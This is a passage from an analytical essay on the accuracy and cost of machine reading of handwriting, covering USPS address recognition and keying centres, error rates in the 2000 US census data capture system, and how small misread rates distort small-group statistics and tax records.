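At 3 cents a letter, the full $153.8 million would pay for keying about 5 billion letters, so the contract was a reasonable bet. Srihari and Setlur report that the number of pieces that needed keying fell from 24 billion in 1996 to 6 billion in 2004. At the same 3 cents, keying 18 billion fewer pieces a year saved about $540 million annually by 2004. This estimate attributes the whole decline to the machines, although customers were also putting barcodes on more of their own letters.

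### Predicted savings and actual savings

The published savings are mostly forecasts or suppliers' claims. Peoples put the first year's savings at $90 million or more. At 3 cents a letter, that would require about 3 billion letters that keyers no longer had to type in. She also estimated that the software had handled 400 million pieces during the 1998 Christmas season, so it would have had to read more than six times as many in the rest of the year. This is possible, but people send the most handwritten mail at Christmas.

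The USPS press release from about 2001 predicted savings of more than $92.5 million a year by 2004, a rise of eight percentage points in the read rate and a fall of up to 50 percent in the error rate. The first two predictions are consistent with each other. Tanton puts the volume at about 47 billion pieces a year, and 8 percent of that is about 3.8 billion. Savings of $92.5 million would then be 2.5 cents for each of those pieces, close to the cost of keying. The prediction about errors is harder to assess because the press release does not give the starting error rate, and "up to" 50 percent could mean any smaller improvement.

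GAO compared forecasts with results for sorting letters into delivery order, but not for address reading itself. The Postal Service had predicted that this sorting would save carriers 27.2 million working hours between 1994 and 1997. Their hours fell by a net 22.5 million, or 83 percent of the forecast. They rose by 5.6 million in the first year, because the Postal Service had lost a labour dispute and had to hire about 18,000 carriers, then fell by 28.1 million over the next three years.

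These results are more reliable than a forecast, but GAO used the Postal Service's data without verifying them, and some of the reduction may have come from unrelated improvements in management. The Postal Service argued that the true saving was larger, because the growth in mail and addresses would have required more carriers without the machines. It calculated that it would have used 30.4 million more hours without them.

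The address readers saved only some of these hours. In the 1997 fiscal year, customers had already printed barcodes on 45 percent of all letters, and the Postal Service barcoded another 36 percent with its own machines and keyers. The remaining 19 percent, about 25 billion letters, had no barcode.

Slow progress in reading addresses held back the rest of the program. GAO attributes the early delays mainly to a shortage of barcoded letters, which arose because remote barcoding arrived late and optical readers performed worse than expected. The Postal Service first hoped to save each carrier two hours a day in the office, but soon reduced this to 80 minutes. GAO's *Postal Service* (1995) had already concluded that the savings from automation were small compared with total labour costs and harder to achieve than the Postal Service had expected.

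### Ballots, medicines and legal notices

A delay of a few days matters much more for a postal ballot, a prescription or a notice that starts a legal time limit than for a birthday card. The 2020 audit divides mail by postal class, not by contents, so it does not show how often such items were misdirected. It also does not attribute any late ballot, prescription or notice to a misread address.

Misread handwriting is also a less likely cause for these items than for private letters. Election offices, pharmacies and courts normally print addresses, and organisations that send a lot of mail often add the barcode themselves. A letter with a correct barcode does not need a handwriting reader, but it can still end up in a tray with an old label.

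To show that a misread had delayed a particular ballot, an investigator would need the envelope or its image, the barcode, and a record of whether the machine or a keyer had supplied the barcode. If the barcode matched the written address, the delay would have come from later handling. If it did not, the investigator would need the record to tell a misread from a keyer's mistake. A voter who knows only that the ballot arrived late has none of this evidence.

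### The last keying centre

The Postal Service always regarded the keying centres as temporary. The first opened in Salt Lake City in 1994, and according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016), people expected it to operate for ten years. The Postal Service had 55 centres in the late 1990s and 15 by about 2005. Only the Salt Lake City centre has remained since 2014.

USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) reports that in April 2024 the centre had more than 730 employees and received about 2.3 million images a day, including some of packages. About 1,070 employees had once keyed 4.2 million a day. According to the same article, machines can read about 99 percent of addresses, compared with less than half in the 1990s.

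That 99 percent is probably the read rate for all mail, most of which has printed addresses. If the 2.3 million images are the remaining 1 percent, the machines process about 230 million pieces a day. That is close to the average of 224 million First-Class letters, printed and handwritten, that the Postal Service processed each day in 2020. The read rate for handwriting alone could be well below 99 percent without lowering the overall rate much.

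At the Salt Lake City mail plant, the overall rate was also a little lower, at 2.5 percent. A manager there told CBS News that about 75,000 of the plant's three million pieces a day had to go to the keying centre (*When the USPS can't decipher bad handwriting*). Neither the manager nor the Postal Service's article gives a misread rate.

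## What misread forms did to census and tax records

A misread that got past the checks in the 2000 US census probably stayed in the data. The people described in a census record normally never check it, and the Census Bureau destroyed the paper forms after the census, though it kept images for the archives. A letter, by contrast, carries its written address until delivery, so someone will eventually see that the barcode is wrong.

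The U.S. Census Bureau published more about its errors than the banks or the Postal Service did about theirs. Its *Census 2000 Data Capture* (2004), by the contractor Donald Kline, draws on 11 documents about the reading system. Only two of them are based on measurements, and those two disagree about which part of the system made the fewest errors.

### How the system read a form

Data Capture System 2000 took in about 152.3 million forms, or some 1.5 billion pages. Households mailed back 83.9 million of the forms, and enumerators filled in 59.7 million. Lockheed Martin built the system, and another contractor, TRW, ran three of the four processing centres with a temporary workforce of more than 10,000. Lockheed Martin's contract was initially worth $49 million, but the two contracts together eventually cost about $520 million.

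A scanner made an image of each page, and a program checked its quality. Optical mark recognition then looked for marks in check boxes, while optical character recognition read the *write-in fields*, where people had written letters or digits. For each character, the software listed several candidates and their positions. Lockheed Martin's own programs then chose among these candidates using context, including dictionaries of expected words, much as AT&T's cheque reader used its grammar.

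When the confidence score was too low, a keyer saw a "snippet" of the image and typed in the whole field. Workers typed in data from damaged forms by reading the paper, and a second person checked every entry.

The centres processed the answers in two passes because the original estimates of keying speed had been too optimistic. The first pass, from March to September 2000, captured answers to the questions put to every household. The second, from August to November, captured the additional answers on the long form, which asked a sample of households about income, work and education.

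It is still uncertain whether a neural network read the characters. VARinsights' *US Census Demands Reliable Imaging Solution*, a marketing paper for the scanner-equipment supplier Kofax, names CGK, the German company that had entered the 1994 test on census answers, as the supplier of the character-recognition software. Knowing the supplier does not tell us which method the software used. NIST had a form reader with a neural-network classifier and gave away the source code, but that does not show that CGK or Lockheed Martin used it. The errors below are therefore best treated as those of a system whose recognition method is unknown.

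When CGK's entry in the 1994 test rejected 40 percent of fields, it misread 26 percent of those it accepted. The 2000 system rejected far fewer fields and, in the Bureau's main quality study, misread less than 1 percent of those it accepted. Much of the difference probably arose because the 2000 task was easier. Unlike the 1994 forms, the 2000 forms had a box for each character and many short answers, such as ages and first names.

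### The accuracy targets and the results

According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the contract set minimum accuracy rates, and the Rochester Institute of Technology Research Corporation measured the actual accuracy on a sample of images and data from the census itself.

| Who or what read the field | Accuracy required | Accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, letters | 98% | 99.6% for letters and digits together |
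| Machine, digits | 98.5% | 99.6% for letters and digits together |
| Machine, check boxes | 99% | Just over 99.8% |
| Keyers working from images | 96.5% | Over 97.8% |
| Machine and keyers combined, write-in fields | – | 99.3% |

The machine's rates cover only the fields it accepted. In the first pass, it accepted 81.2 percent of the write-in fields and read 99.6 percent of those correctly, so it misread about 0.3 percent of all write-in fields, or about 3,200 in a million. If the keyers got 2.2 percent of the other 18.8 percent wrong, they would have added errors in another 0.4 percent of all write-in fields, or about 4,100 in a million. The total of about 0.7 percent matches the measured accuracy of 99.3 percent.

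In the second pass, the machine accepted only 64.8 percent of the write-in fields, so keyers had to type in nearly twice the share they had in the first pass. If the error rates were the same, about 1 percent of the second-pass fields would have been wrong.

The machine also accepted fewer fields on enumerators' forms than on the public's, 79 percent compared with 83 percent. The Rochester researchers suspected that faint pencil marks and incomplete erasures lowered the rate. If so, the U.S. Census Bureau had to key more fields because enumerators used pencil. Its *Census 2000 Gateway* had announced before the census that the system would read answers in pen or pencil.

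Lockheed Martin advertised an accuracy of better than 99 percent. That figure is consistent with the Rochester result, and it came from live census forms instead of a prepared test set. But it is an average over very different questions, and some of the worst errors were in fields that hardly affected the average.

### Why the keyers' higher error rate is misleading

The keyers appear to have made at least five times as many errors per field as the machine. This does not show that the machine read better than people, because it handled the clear answers while the keyers, according to the Rochester researchers, "got the bulk of the messy or ambiguous responses."

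Suppose that 8,000 of 10,000 fields are clear and 2,000 are messy, and that a person and a machine each read all of them.

| Invented example | Person's errors | Machine's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 clear fields | 24 (0.3%) | 32 (0.4%) |
| 2,000 messy fields | 44 (2.2%) | 300 (15%) |
| All 10,000 fields | 68 (0.7%) | 332 (3.3%) |

The person makes fewer errors than the machine on both clear and messy fields. But if the machine keeps the clear fields and passes the messy ones to the person, the published error rates will be 0.4 percent for the machine and 2.2 percent for the person.

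In the 1994 test, too, human keyers made far more errors on the fields that the best machine read with low confidence. To compare the machine with people in 2000, the Bureau would have had to give both the same fields.

The figures support dividing the work between the machine and a person. In the invented example, this produces 76 errors, compared with 68 if the person reads everything, but it saves 80 percent of the typing. Some of the remaining typing was also unnecessary, because the machine had often read the rejected fields correctly.

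### Conklin's evaluation

The second study based on measurements, the Bureau's own *Evaluation of the Quality of the Data Capture System* (Conklin 2003), examined 768,000 short forms and 768,000 long forms. After the census, keyers typed in the whole sample again from the images. A program matched their entries with the original census data, and clerks then judged what the respondent had most likely meant. The original data and the new entries disagreed on about 1.7 million of some 70 million fields, or roughly one in 40.

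Conklin calculated an error rate for each field on each kind of form, leaving out blanks, and then took the median.

| How the census had captured the field | Median error rate, confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Machine, write-in fields | 1.0–1.1% |
| Machine, check boxes | 1.2–1.5% |
| Keyers, both kinds of field | 4.8–5.3% |

The machine accepted 24.9 million of the 31.5 million write-in fields in the sample, or 78.9 percent. If the median error rates were also the averages, the machine would have made about 266,000 errors on these fields, and the keyers about 337,000 on the remaining 6.7 million. The keyers would then account for more than half of the errors, as they do in the Rochester figures. The estimate is rough, because a median gives a rarely used field as much weight as one that nearly everyone fills in.

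Conklin's error rates are more than twice as high as those in the Rochester study. Conklin's rate for the keyers, about 5 percent, would have exceeded the contract's limit of 3.5 percent, while the Rochester study found that they met it easily. The rates differ partly because Conklin's clerks compared each answer with what the respondent had meant, so an entry could follow the keying rules exactly and still count as wrong. The Rochester researchers did not count ambiguous handwriting or different interpretations of an answer as true keying errors.

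The sample also contained equal numbers of short and long forms, although most households received the short one, and Conklin collected the data before the census had finished all its quality checks. He therefore considered his rates upper limits on the errors the technology itself caused.

The error rates may have been too low. If the clerks judged only the fields on which the two readings differed, they missed every mistake that the machine and the second keyer both made, such as reading a badly written 1 as a 7. The evaluation also lost about 10 percent of its data when some discs became corrupted, but Conklin thought the loss was probably random.

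Names had some of the highest error rates at all four processing centres. Error rates for names were significantly higher in five of the twelve census regions, including those that covered New York City, Florida and southern California. Conklin noted that many immigrants lived in these areas and suggested that the higher rates might be due to unfamiliar spellings and poor handwriting by people with limited English. A dictionary of common American names would help least with unfamiliar spellings, and might change a rare surname into a common one.

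A wrong letter in a surname does not remove anyone from the population count, but it matters more if the Bureau later uses the name to find duplicate records or match a person with another file. Such matching would fail more often for immigrants than for other people, even though the average error rate looked low.

### Whether check boxes or handwriting caused more errors

In the Rochester study, the machine made fewer errors on check boxes than on write-in fields, as expected, since a box needs only a mark while a name needs several letters. In a 1998 census rehearsal, the error rate was also lower for check boxes (0.81 percent) than for write-in fields (3.01 percent), although these rates included fields that keyers had typed in. Conklin, however, found more errors on check boxes than on write-in fields.

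Conklin traced the reversal to his scoring rules. For check boxes he required a *hard match*, meaning that the machine had to record exactly the right pattern of marked and unmarked boxes. For write-in fields he used a *soft match*, which counted an answer as wrong only if it differed from the correct one by more than a set amount. Recording two marked boxes when the respondent had marked one was therefore always an error, but reading HERNANDEZ as HERNANDES might not be.

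The two kinds of mistake fit this explanation. About 90 percent of the check-box answers the machine misread had an extra box marked, which is always an error under a hard match. About 86 percent of the write-in answers it misread had the right number of characters but at least one wrong one, which often still counts as correct under a soft match. The Bureau adopted the looser rule after the rehearsal, so the fall from 3.01 to about 1 percent does not measure an improvement in the technology alone.

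A soft match makes sense for a surname but could hide a serious error in a number. If the rule forgave one wrong digit, an age of 84 read as 34 would count as correct. The scoring program also compared how often each character appeared in the two answers. If it ignored the order of the characters, it would have counted no error when a keyer typed 48 instead of 84.

The U.S. Census Bureau concluded that there was no point in choosing a winner between mark recognition and character recognition, because they are different tasks. But it could reduce the check-box errors by changing the form. Many boxes were so close together that a large tick could run into the next one. The boxes also had black outlines, which Conklin believed made the marks harder for the machine to detect.

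The Rochester researchers could find no cause for over half of the errors they classified in the second-pass write-in fields. They regarded this as a good sign, because a well-designed system should be left mostly with random errors. That interpretation is generous, since some of these errors may have come from a fault that nobody had identified. Unlike random errors, such a fault would push the statistics in one direction.

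### Incomes made of eights and nines

The clearest failure in the census data came from keyers. They had to fill a field with eights if they could not work out the number, and with nines if the amount was above a certain limit. The Bureau's statisticians found that nearly 45 percent of the income fields filled with nines were wrong, and also found mistakes in fields filled with eights.

The 45 percent is a share of the fields filled with nines, not of all incomes. The income field had a printed dollar sign, comma and cents, and the Rochester researchers worried that this layout added to the confusion over the codes. For example, someone earning $45,000 might write the number too far to the right, running into the printed cents. A keyer who included the two extra zeros would read it as $4,500,000 and might fill the field with nines.

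A recogniser typically mistakes one digit for another, so it would have to make the same mistake all the way across a field to turn an ordinary income into a row of nines. The keyers, however, had been instructed to type a row of nines. Their training told them to "key what you see", but the codes required them to interpret the answer, and the Rochester researchers considered this conflict the essential problem with keying. TRW had planned its staffing on the assumption that keyers would simply copy what was on the screen. The Bureau then changed the rules, and kept changing them after production had begun. The recogniser contributed to the failure only by rejecting some of these fields, which sent them to a keyer.

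TRW's daily audits nevertheless showed high accuracy during the second pass. Both findings can be true. If one field in 1,000 contains nines and 45 percent of those fields are wrong, they raise the overall error rate by only 0.045 percentage points, which would barely show in an audit of randomly chosen fields.

The effect on income statistics could be much larger. Suppose a million people report their incomes and 1,000 of the fields contain nines, 450 of them wrongly. If the Bureau counted each of those 450 people as earning $1 million when they earned $45,000, it would overstate the average income of the whole million by about $430. The median would barely move, but a count of very rich people would be almost twice the true number.

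Some or all of these errors may never have reached the published figures. The Bureau's statisticians described the problem in a December 2000 memorandum, three weeks after the second pass ended, and its title refers to "actions to correct" the keying errors in the money fields. The Bureau could have people recheck every image with a row of nines, because those codes were easy to find, but it could not search the same way for an income of $54,000 misread as $64,000.

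### How small error rates distort small groups

The false nines did so much damage because genuine nines were rare. Misreadings can distort the count of any small group in a census in the same way, even when the reader is very accurate.

Suppose a group has 50,000 members in a country with 100 million other people. If the system wrongly puts 0.1 percent of the others into the group, it adds 100,000 people. If it also misses 0.1 percent of the real members, the published total is 149,950, about three times the true number, and about two-thirds of the people counted in the group do not belong there. The system has still classified 99.9 percent of the population correctly, well above the 99 percent that the contract required for check boxes.

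Misreadings also change the group's other statistics. If its real members have an average age of 30 and everyone else has an average age of 40, the published average will be nearly 37. Researchers could easily mistake this for the group's true average age.

In general, if *N* people are outside the group, *G* people are in it, *e* is the probability of wrongly adding an outsider and *m* is the probability of losing a member, the false share of the published group is

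*e* × *N* / [*e* × *N* + (1 − *m*) × *G*]

To keep the false share below 5 percent in this example, *e* would have to be under about 0.0026 percent, or one person in 38,000. Missing real members matters far less, because missing even 5 percent of them would lower the total by only 2,500.

The example assumes that all the errors fall into one group. If they were spread evenly over ten groups of this size, each would gain 10,000 people, and one in six of its published members would be counted there by mistake. Errors on a form are rarely spread evenly, however. A tick that runs over the edge of its box ends up in the neighbouring one, so a small group listed next to a large one is at much greater risk of being overcounted than a small group elsewhere on the form.

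The 2000 census had this problem with its question on race, which allowed more than one answer. The system could not assume that a second mark was a mistake, but a stray mark would record a person of one race as having two. Lockheed Martin found such answers hard for a program to settle, so the system sent them to keyers, and the company reported that accuracy rose significantly. The Bureau's own quality checks also concentrated on rare answers, such as multiple races and American Indian tribes, because it expected the contractor to find the gross errors. With a limited number of checkers, this was sensible for the same reason as checking improbable ages.

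Data on couples are especially prone to error, because one wrong mark changes the classification of two people. If a census records the wrong sex for one partner, a different-sex couple is counted as a same-sex couple. Suppose a country has 50 million different-sex couples and 500,000 same-sex couples, and the census records the wrong sex for 0.1 percent of partners. About 100,000 different-sex couples would then be counted as same-sex couples, making up one-sixth of the published total of same-sex couples.

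Such an error may also come from a respondent who ticked the wrong box, which even a perfect reader would reproduce. To tell the two causes apart, someone has to compare the record with the image of the form. If the image shows a mark for "male" and the record has "female", the capture system made the error. If both have "male" but the person's first name is Margaret, the respondent probably ticked the wrong box. Improving the reader would remove only the capture errors, while a clearer form might reduce both kinds.

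### What changes when the form is a tax return

Lockheed Martin worked on tax forms before it worked on the census. According to Nextgov, its work on the Document Processing System of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, led the company to offer its imaging systems to other agencies. The census results are a poor guide to the harm that misreads can do on a tax return, even though the two tasks look alike.

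Misreading wages of $41,300 as $47,300 would barely change a census average, but on a tax return it would add $720 to the taxpayer's bill at a tax rate of 12 percent.

The tax authority has a better chance of catching this error, because the figures on a return have to add up. If the taxpayer also had $250 in interest and wrote a total of $41,550, the misread wages and the interest would not add up to that total. Employers also report wages separately, so the authority can compare the two figures. As with deposit slips, a mismatch may be the writer's own mistake, but an agency that automatically sends a bill whenever the figures disagree would charge some people for its own misreads.

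Identification numbers have no such arithmetic check. The American Social Security number also lacks a check character, which the Italian tax code has, so a misread digit can produce a number that belongs to someone else. If a machine misread 0.4 percent of these numbers, the error rate for accepted write-in fields in the Rochester study, a million returns would contain 4,000 wrong numbers. Comparing the name on the return with the name registered for the number would expose most of these errors, provided the machine had read the name correctly.

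Unlike a person whose age is wrong in the census, someone who receives an unexpected tax bill can check it against a copy of the return. But as with cheques, people who gain from a misread have little reason to report it, so complaints would mainly reveal errors that cost taxpayers money.
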